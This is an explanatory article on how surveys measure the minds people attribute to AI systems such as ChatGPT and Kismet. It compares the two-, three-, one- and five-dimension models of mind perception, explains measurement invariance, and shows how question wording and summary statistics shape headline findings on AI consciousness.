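# How studies measure the minds people see in AI systems, and which systems they cover

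## What does it mean to perceive a mind in a machine?

Mind perception is the act of judging that something has mental capacities, such as thinking, wanting or feeling, whether or not it really has them. People routinely judge one another this way, and they do the same with dogs, gods, companies and computers. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study mind perception mostly through surveys. They describe a robot or a chatbot to volunteers and ask how capable it is of planning, remembering, enjoying itself or suffering. The thing the volunteers rate is called the *target*.

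Two surveys that seem to disagree about whether people see a mind in ChatGPT can both be right, because the researchers asked about different capacities and counted the answers in different ways. Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States. According to the University of Waterloo, two thirds of them thought that tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 US residents rate a range of AI systems, animals and objects. They found no significant difference between the ratings of ChatGPT and a rock for the capacity to feel pleasure and pain.

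These judgements have practical consequences. Waytz, Gray and colleagues, in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, argue that people grant moral rights to things they think can feel, and assign responsibility to things they think can plan and act. Ladak and colleagues found both links for AI systems, and they warn that people who blame a self-driving car may place less blame on the company that made it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) gave 410 people general-knowledge questions along with advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Participants who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took the advice more often, but those who thought it more capable of emotion took it slightly less often.

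### Having a mind, and seeming to have one

Whether a machine has a mind, whether people say it has one, and whether they treat it as if it had one are separate questions. Kang and Kim (2026), in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, call the first ontological, meaning that it concerns what the system is. Surveys of the public cannot answer it, because people's answers about a system such as ChatGPT are evidence of what those people think. Peters (2026) reports in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* that most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious, while the book *AI and Consciousness* argues that no one, including the experts, knows. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) note that people can differ greatly over the mind of the same entity, and that their perceptions can contradict the biological evidence.

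What people say is easier to study. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, an internal conversational system, was sentient because it seemed able to discuss emotions and morality. Google rejected the claim, according to the article *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, but it is still an example of a person saying that a machine has a mind. However, people don't always believe what they say. Peters gives the example of Replika, a companion chatbot whose owners advertise that it "cares" but mention on a help page that it is not a sentient being. Survey respondents may also give the answer they think the researcher expects.

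People can also treat a machine as if it had a mind without either of these. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it the *intentional stance* when we predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as though it had beliefs and aims. Theriault and Young (2014) note that people can think of a clock or a car as having its own agenda while understanding that a real mind might need a brain. The same strategy works on chatbots. People can predict ChatGPT's answers rather well by imagining a helpful and honest assistant with goals to match, as *Three frameworks for AI mentality* explains, and they need not believe that the assistant exists.

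The opposite mismatch also occurs. Peters describes a user who sincerely denies that chatbots are conscious but still feels guilty after insulting one. A direct question would capture only the denial. Researchers call a direct question an *explicit measure* and an indicator taken from behaviour or an indirect task an *implicit measure*. The advice experiment by Colombatto and colleagues shows why it helps to look at behaviour. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also said they trusted it more in general, but were no more inclined to follow its advice.

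### Agency and experience

Many researchers divide the mind that people perceive into two parts. *Agency* is the perceived capacity to plan, act and control oneself. *Experience* is the perceived capacity to sense and feel, including pain, pleasure, hunger and fear. Waytz and colleagues mention a driver whose car lurches forward while braking and who begins to feel that it has a mind of its own. The driver is beginning to attribute agency to the car, because it seems to have intentions. A dog owner who hears a yelp and assumes that the dog is hurt is attributing experience.

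Each half has a moral counterpart. *Moral agency* is the capacity to do right or wrong. *Moral patiency* is the capacity to be treated rightly or wrongly, which a baby has long before anyone would hold it responsible for its actions.

### Words that change meaning between studies

*Phenomenal consciousness* means having subjective experience. Philosophers usually say that there is "something it is like" to be a conscious entity, a phrase Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* quotes from a research paper. *Sentience*, as used here, is the narrower capacity for positive and negative experiences. Peters gives the example of a white wall, which a person can consciously see without finding it pleasant or unpleasant. A creature whose experiences were all like that would be conscious but not sentient. A respondent can therefore consistently say that ChatGPT is slightly conscious but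 feels no pain. This distinction may explain some of the difference between the two headline findings, but it is hard to say how much because people often confuse the two ideas. Peters thinks the confusion matters ethically, since many philosophers consider sentience sufficient for moral status.

Seeing intelligence in a system is different from seeing experience in it. Colombatto and colleagues asked about roughly ten capacities related to intelligence, including memory, planning, reasoning and knowing, and about ten related to experience, including happiness, fear, guilt and hope. On a scale from 1 to 100, ChatGPT averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Whether people "see a mind" in ChatGPT therefore depends on which capacities are meant.

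Intelligence is also not quite the same as agency, though researchers often treat the two as closely related. Ladak and colleagues measured agency with one question about making plans and working towards goals and another about self-control. No AI system in their study averaged as high as 40 out of 100. The gap between those scores and the 59 isn't enough to conclude that the two groups of participants disagreed about AI, because something can hold a lot of knowledge without having any self-control, as a reference work does. The meaning of "experience" also varies between studies. Ladak and colleagues used it to mean pain and pleasure, while the list that Colombatto and colleagues used included admiration and relief but not pain.

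*Anthropomorphism* is the attribution of human-like properties to something that is not human. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, distinguish it from mind perception, which they regard as the broader process. The two largely overlap, but someone who thinks an ant can feel pain perceives a mind in it without making it especially human, and someone who calls a robot vacuum cleaner "he" may have no view about its inner life. Freire and colleagues also describe the *ELIZA effect*, named after an early chatbot, in which users read more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. That term implies that the user is mistaken, whereas "mind perception" leaves open whether the perceiver is right. Not all papers separate these terms; *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, for example, lists mind perception, anthropomorphism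 and "theory of mind" as common names for the attribution of consciousness to others. The wording of a study's questions is therefore a safer guide to what it measured than the term in its title.

### Models, chatbots and the frontier

A *large language model* (LLM) is an AI system trained on enormous amounts of text to mimic human writing (MIT Technology Review, *Minds of machines*, 2023). Given some text, it computes which fragments are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the reply is complete.

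A chatbot is a product that a company builds around such a model. In the name ChatGPT, "Chat" refers to the conversational product and "GPT" (generative pre-trained transformer) to the type of model. The company adds an interface, safety policies and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that users normally don't see. It also trains the model further in how to respond. Kang and Kim note that these changes can lead a deployed model to hedge or decline when someone asks it for judgements about consciousness. When a chatbot tells a user that it has no feelings, the answer may therefore reflect company policy.

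The distinction also affects what participants are rating. OpenAI has used a series of models in ChatGPT since releasing it in November 2022, but the descriptions that Ladak and colleagues and Colombatto and colleagues gave participants named only the product and its maker, not the version. Participants were therefore rating a brand, based on whatever they had heard about it or remembered from using it.

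A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A model that was at the frontier when a team collected its data may be well behind it when the article appears, so any claim about how people view frontier AI needs a date.

### How a typical study works

Researchers first choose which entities people will rate. These often include *comparison entities*, which give the AI's rating a reference point. A score of 12 out of 100, for example, means little without knowing what a frog would score. Not every study uses comparisons, and Colombatto and colleagues asked only about ChatGPT. *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) included a single robot, Kismet, alongside entities such as a frog, a baby, a dead woman and God.

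Researchers most often present the targets with a photograph and a *vignette*, a short written description, though some teams show videos or real chatbot replies. The descriptions are seldom neutral. Participants in the study by Gray and colleagues read that Kismet was a "sociable" robot that perceives social signals and answers with "his own" signals, so the text implied some mind and a gender before anyone rated the robot. Ladak and colleagues tried to limit this problem by giving every description the same structure and similar length, and by drawing each picture at random from a set of three. But saying that a companion chatbot offers "empathic interactions" will still influence readers to some degree, even if the descriptions are matched in length.

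Researchers next decide which capacities to ask about, how many questions to ask about each, and what form the answers should take. More questions give a fuller picture of each target but tire participants, which is why Ladak and colleagues, with so many targets, asked only two questions per capacity. A typical question was "To what extent can this entity experience physical or emotional pain?", which participants answered on a scale from 0 ("Not at all") to 100 ("A great deal"). Gray and colleagues instead showed respondents two characters side by side and had them judge which was more capable of, say, feeling afraid. Such comparisons are good for ranking characters but can't show whether a respondent thinks either one feels fear at all.

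The researchers then have to turn hundreds of answers into a few scores. They may average the answers to questions that belong together, or use *factor analysis*, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, to find out which questions those are. They also choose how to summarise the participants, which can change how a result is reported. In the advice experiment, 57% of participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness above the minimum. On the scale from 1 to 100, the average rating was about 22, and the median, the rating of the person in the middle, was 6. Researchers could truthfully report that most participants granted ChatGPT some possibility of consciousness, or that the typical participant placed it very near the bottom of the scale.

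Last, the researchers compare the targets and decide which differences to take seriously. The 26 entities form 325 pairs, some of which will differ by chance alone, so Ladak and colleagues applied a correction to limit false positives. ChatGPT did not differ significantly from a rock, meaning that the data revealed no reliable difference between them, but this does not show that people see them as equals. A dinner plate averaged 3.64 out of 100 for experience, so at least a few participants must have rated it above zero. If every answer above the minimum counted as "some" capacity for feeling, those participants would have attributed it to the plate.

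## How many dimensions does a perceived mind have?

Two participants might both rate a robot's "mind" at 50 out of 100, one because they think it can plan but cannot suffer, and the other because they think the opposite. A single average would hide their disagreement, so researchers study which capacities people group together. Depending on the study, they have found from one to five groups, and *Perceived AGI* (2026), a paper on what makes AI systems believable, calls the number "genuinely unsettled". Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the targets and questions each team chose, and from what it correlated with what.

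The usual tool is factor analysis, which starts from a table of answers with one column for each capacity. A computer calculates the correlation between every pair of columns, which runs from 1 (they rise and fall together) through 0 (no linear relation) to −1 (one rises as the other falls). It then looks for a few underlying quantities, called *factors*, that could account for all these correlations. A capacity's *loading* on a factor shows how closely the two are related. Many researchers use a similar method, *principal component analysis*, which condenses the columns into a few weighted combinations. Researchers tend to call the results of either method "dimensions".

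Researchers have to decide how many dimensions to keep. A component's *eigenvalue* is the amount of variation it covers, where 1 is the variation in an average capacity. A common rule is to keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Researchers then usually *rotate* the solution, turning the axes until each capacity loads mainly on one of them. Rotation makes the dimensions easier to name and changes how much variation each one covers, but not the total.

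The number of dimensions a study finds can also depend on whether the rows of the table stand for targets or for people, even when the questions are identical.

### Two dimensions from thirteen characters

The most influential answer is two dimensions, which Gray and colleagues found in 2007 using online surveys about 13 characters: a seven-week-old fetus, a baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and the robot Kismet. In each of 18 surveys, respondents compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on a single capacity, such as feeling pain, using a five-point scale with "both equally" in the middle. Six more surveys covered personal judgements, such as which character the respondent would save from destruction. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys, with some taking more than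 one.

Gray and colleagues averaged the answers for each character, which gave a table of 13 characters by 18 capacities. Two components had eigenvalues above 1 and together accounted for 97% of the variation. The researchers named one component "experience". It included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The other, "agency", included self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought.

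In Harvard University's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), respondents saw adults as high in both experience and agency, and the dead woman as low in both. They saw the baby as high in experience but low in agency, and God as the reverse. They saw the fetus and the man in a vegetative state as having little agency and a middling amount of experience. Later researchers describe Kismet as very low in experience and middling in agency compared with the other characters.

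The two groups overlap. Gray and colleagues reported that hunger loads mainly on experience (0.97, against 0.15 on agency) and self-control mainly on agency (0.97, against 0.18 on experience). But consciousness loads about equally on experience (0.71) and agency (0.69), as does thought (0.68 and 0.73), so a high score for experience is not the same as a high score for consciousness.

The article also reports that experience accounted for 88% of the variation and agency for 8%, but these figures describe the components before rotation. Squaring and adding up the published loadings shows that, after rotation, each dimension accounts for about 48%. The component that accounted for 88% is a general scale from less mind to more mind, on which nearly every capacity rises together.

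Even so, the second dimension captured differences that a single scale would have missed. When Gray and colleagues asked which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, the answers correlated at 0.82 with agency but only 0.22 with experience. When they asked which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. These numbers are rough because they rest on only 13 characters, but the difference is large.

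### Body, heart and mind

In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argued that Gray and colleagues had found how people tell one being from another, which may not be how people think a mind is organised. Each participant in their studies rated a target on 40 capacities, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). The list included close variants of the original 18 capacities, along with others such as seeing things, feeling nauseated and holding beliefs.

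In the first of four studies, 405 US adults rated either a beetle or a robot from only a photograph and a label. The researchers chose these two because people disagree about them, whereas almost everyone would give a human adult the highest ratings. The second study repeated the first with 406 new people. In the third, 200 people rated the beetle and the robot side by side. In the fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, which ranged from a stapler to a human adult. The four studies had 1,442 participants in total.

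All four studies produced the same three factors. *Body* covers hunger, pain, tiredness, fear and, to the researchers' surprise, free will. *Heart* covers embarrassment, pride, guilt, telling right from wrong and self-restraint. *Mind* covers remembering, recognising someone, seeing, hearing, communicating and working towards a goal. Each factor mixes capacities to feel or sense with capacities to act, which the earlier division separated.

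Weisman and colleagues found that participants readily granted a robot some kinds of experience, such as seeing things and sensing temperatures, but denied it several kinds of agency, such as free will and telling right from wrong. Describing the robot as having low experience and middling agency hides these differences. A single agency score could easily hide similar differences in a chatbot, which might score high for communication and low for morality, because Gray and colleagues count both capacities as agency.

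*Children's intuitions about the structure of mental life* (2017), by Weisman, Dweck and Markman, found that children separate bodily, social-emotional and perceptual-cognitive capacities, as adults do. The researchers asked 200 children aged seven to nine, and 200 adults, simpler questions about a beetle or a robot, to be answered "no", "kinda" or "yes". The children attributed much more social-emotional capacity to both the beetle and the robot than the adults did, even though the two groups sorted the capacities in much the same way.

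### Why the two designs give different answers

An invented example shows how sound analyses can find either two or three dimensions. Suppose researchers have average ratings out of 100 for pain and planning. A rock gets 0 for both, a dog gets 90 for pain and 40 for planning, and an adult gets 95 for both. Across these three targets, the correlation between pain and planning is about 0.84, so a factor analysis would tend to group them into one dimension.

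Now suppose four people rate the same robot for pain and planning, and give it (0, 20), (0, 80), (20, 20) and (20, 80). Of the two people who rated its pain at 0, one rated its planning at 20 and the other at 80, and the same is true of the two who rated its pain at 20. Someone's pain rating therefore doesn't help predict their planning rating, and the correlation is zero. This is consistent with the result for the rock, the dog and the adult. Things that can feel pain also tend to be able to plan, but a person who grants the robot a little pain is no more likely than anyone else to think it can plan.

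Gray and colleagues analysed differences between targets. They had little choice, because each survey covered one capacity and few respondents took more than one survey. In their table, the ratings from the four people who rated the robot would become a single row, (10, 50), which would not show their disagreement.

The result of this kind of analysis also depends heavily on which targets the researchers include, even when no one's ratings change. If they replace the rock with a robot that averages (0, 60), the correlation drops from 0.84 to about 0.20. If they keep the rock and add a chair and a tree, both at (0, 0), it rises to about 0.90.

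Weisman and colleagues' analysis mixed differences between raters with differences between targets. Each row of their table was a person, but they pooled the people who had rated the beetle with those who had rated the robot. Suppose four more people rate a beetle, at (60, 0), (60, 20), (80, 0) and (80, 20). The correlation is zero among these four and zero among the four who rated the robot. Across all eight it is about −0.63, purely because people think beetles feel more and plan less than robots.

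The real data contain a clear case of this. In the first study, doing computations had a loading of −0.73 on the body factor, presumably because people thought the robot could compute and the beetle could feel hunger. In the fourth study, which had 21 targets, the same capacity loaded most strongly on the heart factor, at 0.51. The different mix of targets is a more plausible reason for the shift than a change in how Americans saw computation.

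Weisman and colleagues originally planned to analyse the beetle and the robot separately, but they pooled the data because an analysis of one target only picks out capacities that people disagree about for that target. They report that the separate analyses give broadly consistent results, but the most reliable finding within each target was a split between emotions and perception. The evidence for a distinct body factor is therefore weaker for robots alone than the pooled result suggests.

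They also tested whether their longer list of capacities explained the difference from Gray and colleagues. They repeated the original survey with 248 people and again found two dimensions. They then used the same pairwise comparisons with their own 40 capacities and 549 people, and still found two, so the length of the list was not the main cause. They argue that comparing characters draws people's attention to the differences between beings, while rating one character on many capacities draws attention to the structure of its mind. But changing the format also changed the data that went into the correlations, and their experiment cannot show whether this or the shift in attention explains the difference.

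### One dimension, or as many as five

In a later experiment, reported in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022) had 270 psychology students rate each of 40 entities (43 in the final study) on every capacity. The entities included people, animals, a rock, a cyclone, Google and Siri. Some students finished one entity before moving on to the next, while others rated all the entities on one capacity at a time. The order made no real difference, which counts somewhat against the idea that attention is responsible.

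Tzelios and colleagues found a single dimension in both studies, running from no mind to a highly developed one. It accounted for 80% to 85% of the variation, and nearly all of their nine methods for counting dimensions indicated just one. Gray and colleagues' first component accounted for 88% before rotation, so the two data sets may be more alike than their conclusions. Gray and colleagues kept a second component because its eigenvalue was 1.46, which is 8% of the variation across 18 capacities. Each study by Tzelios and colleagues asked about only six to nine capacities, so a component accounting for 8% would have an eigenvalue between about 0.5 and 0.7, and the popular rule of keeping only components with eigenvalues above 1 would discard it. Tzelios and colleagues did not rely on that rule, so it cannot fully explain the difference, but they accept that including more capacities might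 have changed the result. The HRI Scale Database's *Unidimensional Mind Perception* (2025) lists remembering, self-control and acting morally among the capacities they used, but nothing about planning, communicating or thinking.

Their finding is still useful, because people do seem to have a rough sense of how much mind a thing has. This sense works well for ordering a list that runs from rocks to adults, but less well for a machine that seems to plan without feeling anything.

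Researchers sometimes combine subscales into one score for a weaker reason. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, a study of how people judge robots' moral decisions, averaged 17 questions from four subscales because their *Cronbach's alpha* was 0.97. Alpha measures consistency, and it rises with both the average correlation between questions and the number of questions. With 17 questions, an average correlation of about 0.66 is enough to reach 0.97, so the questions could easily still form separate groups.

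In *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) asked 500 people in Japan to rate a friend, a baby, a frog, a tree, a communication robot, a supercomputer and a god in two ways. Participants answered the original 18 questions about capacities, and they also placed each target on a *semantic differential scale*, made up of 21 pairs of opposite adjectives such as "cold" and "warm". The capacity ratings gave two dimensions, which the researchers matched with experience and agency. The adjective ratings gave two main dimensions, "emotion" and "intelligence", which correlated with the first pair at 0.80 and 0.75. The researchers set aside a third adjective dimension that explained less than 5% of the variation.

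The match is looser than those figures imply. Takahashi and colleagues report no rotation, and all 18 capacities, including planning and self-control, load more strongly on their "experience" dimension than on "agency". Their first dimension is therefore closer to the general scale of more or less mind. The adjective pair that loads most strongly on "emotion" is "bad" and "nice", ahead of "unemotional" and "emotional", so that dimension may partly measure simple liking.

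The largest number of dimensions is five, from Malle (2019), *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?* He reports both three and five dimensions, in answer to different questions, and later papers disagree about what he found. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) lists structures with one, two or three dimensions, while Ladak and colleagues also list one with five, which is probably Malle's.

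Malle found three dimensions each time he asked which capacities a target has. One study used 28 questions about 16 targets, another used 54 questions about an adult, a toddler, a cat and a home-care robot, and the last used a pool of 42 questions. *Affect* covers bodily needs and emotions. *Moral and mental regulation* covers values, planning and understanding other minds. *Reality interaction* covers perceiving, learning, communicating and acting. To decide how many dimensions to keep, Malle relied mainly on *parallel analysis*, which compares the eigenvalues of the real data with those of shuffled data, which have no structure. This method is stricter than the popular rule. In one study, that rule or a similar one would have kept between 6 and 13 dimensions, while parallel analysis supported 3 or 4.

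Malle found the five dimensions when he asked 159 people which capacities they would *want* a home robot or a military robot to have. Affect split into negative and positive feelings, and moral capacities separated from social understanding. Parallel analysis again suggested three dimensions, but Malle could not make sense of them and chose five because they were clear. These dimensions describe design preferences, and a person who wants a robot that never gets angry may have no view about whether today's robots do.

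Malle excluded participants whose answers varied by no more than one point on an eight-point scale, including 27 people in his second study. This rule no doubt removed some people who were answering carelessly, but it would also remove anyone who answered zero to everything because they firmly believed that a robot has no mind. Excluding such people makes the capacities look more independent of one another than they otherwise would.

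In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, Weisman, King and Humphreys (2025) settled on yet another number of factors, four, after asking 301 US adults how far newborns, nine-month-olds and five-year-olds have each of 60 capacities. The factors were bodily sensation, social connection, cognition and control, and negative affect (feelings such as frustration and distress). Parallel analysis supported four factors, but on the same answers the rule that had produced body, heart and mind in 2017 gave two, and a criterion that weighs fit against complexity gave eight.

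Negative affect was the weakest of the four factors, accounting for 10% of the variation they explained together. In a follow-up study with 304 people, the researchers asked five questions for each factor, and negative affect's share rose to 25%. So a factor's share depends partly on how many questions researchers ask about it. The choice of targets probably mattered too. Adults think that newborns already feel hunger but cannot yet plan, and comparing different ages brings out that contrast.

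| Study | What each person rated | Number of questions | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | 13 characters in pairs, on one capacity | 18 across all surveys | Two |
| Weisman and colleagues, adults rating a range of entities | One target, or two side by side | 40 | Three |
| Tzelios and colleagues | All of 40 or 43 entities | 6 to 9 | One |
| Takahashi and colleagues | All of seven targets | 18, plus 21 adjective pairs | Two from the capacities |
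| Malle, capacities that targets have | One target | 28 to 54 | Three |
| Malle, capacities people want in a robot | One kind of robot | 41 to 60 | Three to five |
| Weisman and colleagues, adults rating infants and children | Three or 13 ages | 60 or 20 | Four |

Most of these results can be true together. The single dimension describes the broad ranking that appears when the targets range from objects to adults. The five dimensions come from asking about preferences, and the fourth factor for infants appears when researchers ask many questions about distress. The disagreement over whether there are two dimensions or three is more substantial. Malle started from one list of questions and Weisman and colleagues from another, and both found that remembering and communicating form a separate group from moral capacities, although Gray and colleagues had put all of these under agency. But Malle's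 and Weisman's teams each pooled people who had rated different targets, so neither has shown that the same three groups describe how people think about any single machine. Colombatto and Fleming's two factors for technology do not settle the disagreement, and tests in other countries have reproduced the three-part structure less well than tests in the United States.

It makes sense for a study of AI to choose dimensions that fit its question. Two may be enough to study blame and protection. But a study of what people think a chatbot can do would lose a lot of information if it averaged ratings of memory and morality together.

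### When does a score mean the same thing for two targets?

Even a good set of dimensions does not guarantee that a score of 30 for a chatbot means the same as a score of 30 for a dog. Statisticians call the condition that it does *measurement invariance*. They usually write a person's answer to one question as

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the observed answer, and η (eta) is the underlying perception, for instance how much experience the person sees in the target. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the answer changes when η increases by one point. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε (epsilon) is error, such as a slip of the mouse.

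Researchers test for invariance in steps. *Configural* invariance requires the same questions to belong to the same factors for both targets. If pain shares a factor with joy for dogs but with memory for chatbots, the comparison stops at this step.

At the *metric* level, each question also has the same loading (λ) for both targets. Suppose a question about fear has a λ of 1 for dogs and 0.2 for chatbots. A person who comes to see 30 points more experience in each would raise the dog's rating by 30 points and the chatbot's by only 6. When the loadings match, researchers can compare relationships, such as whether perceived experience predicts moral concern as strongly for chatbots as for dogs.

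At the *scalar* level, the intercepts match as well. Suppose that someone sees 30 points of experience in both dogs and chatbots, and that λ is 1 for both. If τ is 10 for dogs, because people are used to saying that animals feel pain, and 0 for chatbots, the answers will be 40 and 30 even though the perceived experience is the same. Most headline comparisons, such as "people think ChatGPT feels less than an ant", compare averages, so they need invariance at this level.

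Testing whether loadings are equal across targets requires many people per target, each answering several questions. Gray and colleagues' table gives a single row of averages for Kismet, so separate loadings for the robot cannot be estimated. Weisman and colleagues' study of 21 entities had between 17 and 24 raters for each, far too few for 40 questions. Their first study had about 200 raters each for the beetle and the robot, enough for a basic test, but a pooled analysis assumes equal loadings.

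### The trouble with hunger

Questions about the body make the test even harder. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) mentions feeling tired as a typical question for research on AI systems, and psychologists' lists also include hunger and nausea. Nearly everyone will rate software at zero on these questions.

If everyone rates a chatbot's hunger at zero, the ratings don't vary, so their correlation with any other item is undefined. Researchers then can't estimate a loading for hunger from the chatbot data, although hunger is one of the best indicators of experience for animals. Without that loading, they can't fit the same model to both targets or test even configural invariance. In practice a few people will answer above zero, but the estimate then depends on those few, some of whom may have misread the question or been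 joking.

Questions about bodily states also distort average scores. If a participant thinks a mouse and a chatbot are equally capable of joy and fear, she might give both of them 40 on each. She then gives the mouse 100 for hunger and 80 for nausea, and the chatbot zero for both. Across the four questions, the mouse averages 65 and the chatbot 20. The 45-point gap comes entirely from hunger and nausea, which she rules out for the chatbot because she knows software has no stomach.

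Because hunger is part of experience, the chatbot's lower score is fair if "experience" means the full set of sensations that an animal has. But researchers often use the score to discuss whether people think a machine has feelings, or whether they would mind harming it, and for those purposes the participant's 40 for joy and fear is more informative. The original study has the same problem. Hunger had the highest loading on experience of all 18 capacities, so some of Kismet's very low score may reflect only that robots don't eat.

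According to Takahashi and colleagues, someone who meets a very human-like android may have a strong sense that it is hungry but still answer "no" because they know it is a machine. The researchers tried adjectives to avoid this problem. But their list included the pairs "unbiological/biological" and "mechanical/humanlike", and a person can answer both from general knowledge without forming any impression of a mind.

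Questions about bodily feelings may also have influenced Takahashi and colleagues' most striking result, that robots and supercomputers scored higher on agency than human adults did. The researchers suggest a cultural explanation. But hunger, pain and fear have loadings of around −0.5 on their agency dimension, so a score built from those loadings rises when participants say that a target, such as a supercomputer, can't feel them.

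One remedy is to leave out the bodily questions, as Malle did in one of his studies of robots, on the grounds that hunger and physiology do not apply to them. The remaining questions compare a robot with an animal more fairly, but they no longer cover what people are most certain of about animals. Another option is to keep the bodily questions, report them separately, and let their loadings and intercepts differ between targets while holding those of the other questions equal. Statisticians call this *partial invariance*, and it requires enough other questions that work the same way for both targets.

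Pain is harder to classify than hunger. Gray and colleagues asked about "physical or emotional pain" in a single question. If the same question were asked about a chatbot, a participant who was sure that it had no nerves but suspected that an insult might hurt it could reasonably answer either way. The researchers would not know which kind of pain the answer was based on.

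## How much do the wording and the answer scale change the result?

Two 2023 surveys asked Americans similar questions about ChatGPT and got very different results. In one, 67% of participants granted it at least some possibility of conscious experience. In the other, 10% said it was sentient. Much of the gap may come from how the questions were worded and which answers participants could choose.

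### Two surveys of ChatGPT

Colombatto and Fleming ran the first survey in July 2023 and published it the next year as *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*. Their 300 participants read a short description of ChatGPT, then rated its capacity for phenomenal consciousness from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that 67% attributed some conscious experience to ChatGPT, a figure that includes everyone who chose a number from 2 to 100. The average rating was about 26.

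Participants also rated other mental states, and their ratings fell into two groups, experience and intelligence. Colombatto and colleagues found the same two groups in their advice experiment a year later, where experience accounted for 45% of the variation and intelligence for 19%. Everyone in that experiment rated ChatGPT, so the two groups reflect differences in how participants saw it. Ratings of consciousness rose with both, but more strongly with experience, which suggests that many participants took "conscious" to mean something close to "has feelings".

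The two surveys found different links between AI use and attributed consciousness. In 2023, people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. The 2024 experiment separately measured use of digital assistants, general chatbots and "social AI" such as Replika and Character AI, and only use of social AI was related to the consciousness ratings. On an eight-step frequency scale, from never to more than once a day, each step up in social AI use went with a rating about 4.5 points higher. For chatbots, the difference was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who use companion apps may also use ChatGPT heavily, so a survey that measures only ChatGPT use could pick up a link that comes from companion apps. Neither survey shows that use causes the belief, since people who readily see minds in machines may be the ones who seek out a companion app.

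The 10% comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, have run among US adults since 2021. They gave respondents a definition of sentience and asked them directly whether it applied. In the 2023 results, 10% thought ChatGPT was sentient and 20% thought some AI already was.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes a newer wave, from November and December 2024, in which two samples answered the same questions. One had 1,099 people and matched the US census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The other had 1,510 people from Prolific, an online platform where people take part in studies for money. The institute ran a further wave in 2025, according to *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026).

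| Survey | Data collected | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | July 2023 | ChatGPT's consciousness, from 1 to 100 | 67% above 1; mean 26 |
| AIMS | 2023 | Whether ChatGPT is sentient | 10% yes |
| AIMS | 2023 | Whether any AI is already sentient | 20% yes |
| Colombatto and colleagues | July–August 2024 | ChatGPT's consciousness, from 1 to 100 | 57% above 1; mean 22; median 6 |
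| AIMS, census-matched sample | November–December 2024 | Whether sentient robots or AIs exist | 17% yes, 45% no, 38% not sure |
| AIMS, Prolific sample | November–December 2024 | Whether sentient robots or AIs exist | 11% yes, 64% no, 25% not sure |

The two surveys from 2024 make the best comparison because both teams recruited Americans through Prolific within a few months of each other and asked for a sample that resembled the population. In one, 57% of participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness above 1, the lowest point on the scale. In the other, 11% said that sentient AIs exist, even though a "yes" could refer to any robot or AI. Including everyone who was not sure raises that figure to only 36%. If the two samples are as alike as they seem, at least a fifth of these people would answer "no" to the question about sentience but still rate ChatGPT's consciousness above 1.

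Some of them may be distinguishing consciousness from sentience, while others may think the answer is no but be unwilling to call it clear. The figures don't show how many people are in each group, and no one in either study answered both questions.

### From "not the lowest answer" to "most people say yes"

The lowest point on Colombatto and Fleming's scale is labelled "clearly does not have conscious experiences". A participant who thinks ChatGPT almost certainly has none, but hesitates over the word "clearly", has to choose 2 or higher. She is then counted in the 67%, along with someone who has no idea whether it is conscious and someone who is convinced it is as conscious as a person.

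An invented example shows how much the choice of summary matters. Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's capacity for feeling from 0 to 100, and their ratings are 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20 and 35. The mean is 10 and the median is 7.5. A journalist could report that 70% of people think the chatbot may have feelings, because seven of the ten chose a number above zero, or that nobody leaned towards thinking so, because all ten ratings were below the midpoint.

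The mean alone can also mislead. If nine people choose 0 and the tenth chooses 100, the mean is again 10, but only 10% are above zero. This group has nine sceptics and one person with no doubts, while the first group is mildly unsure.

In the 2024 experiment, the median rating was only 6, but ratings were widely spread and at least one participant chose 100. Calculated from the published figures, the average among people who chose something above 1 hardly changed, at about 38 in 2023 and 37 in 2024. The overall mean fell from 26 to 22 mostly because more people chose the lowest answer, 43% compared with 33% the year before. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that this reflects differences between the samples, not a change in public opinion.

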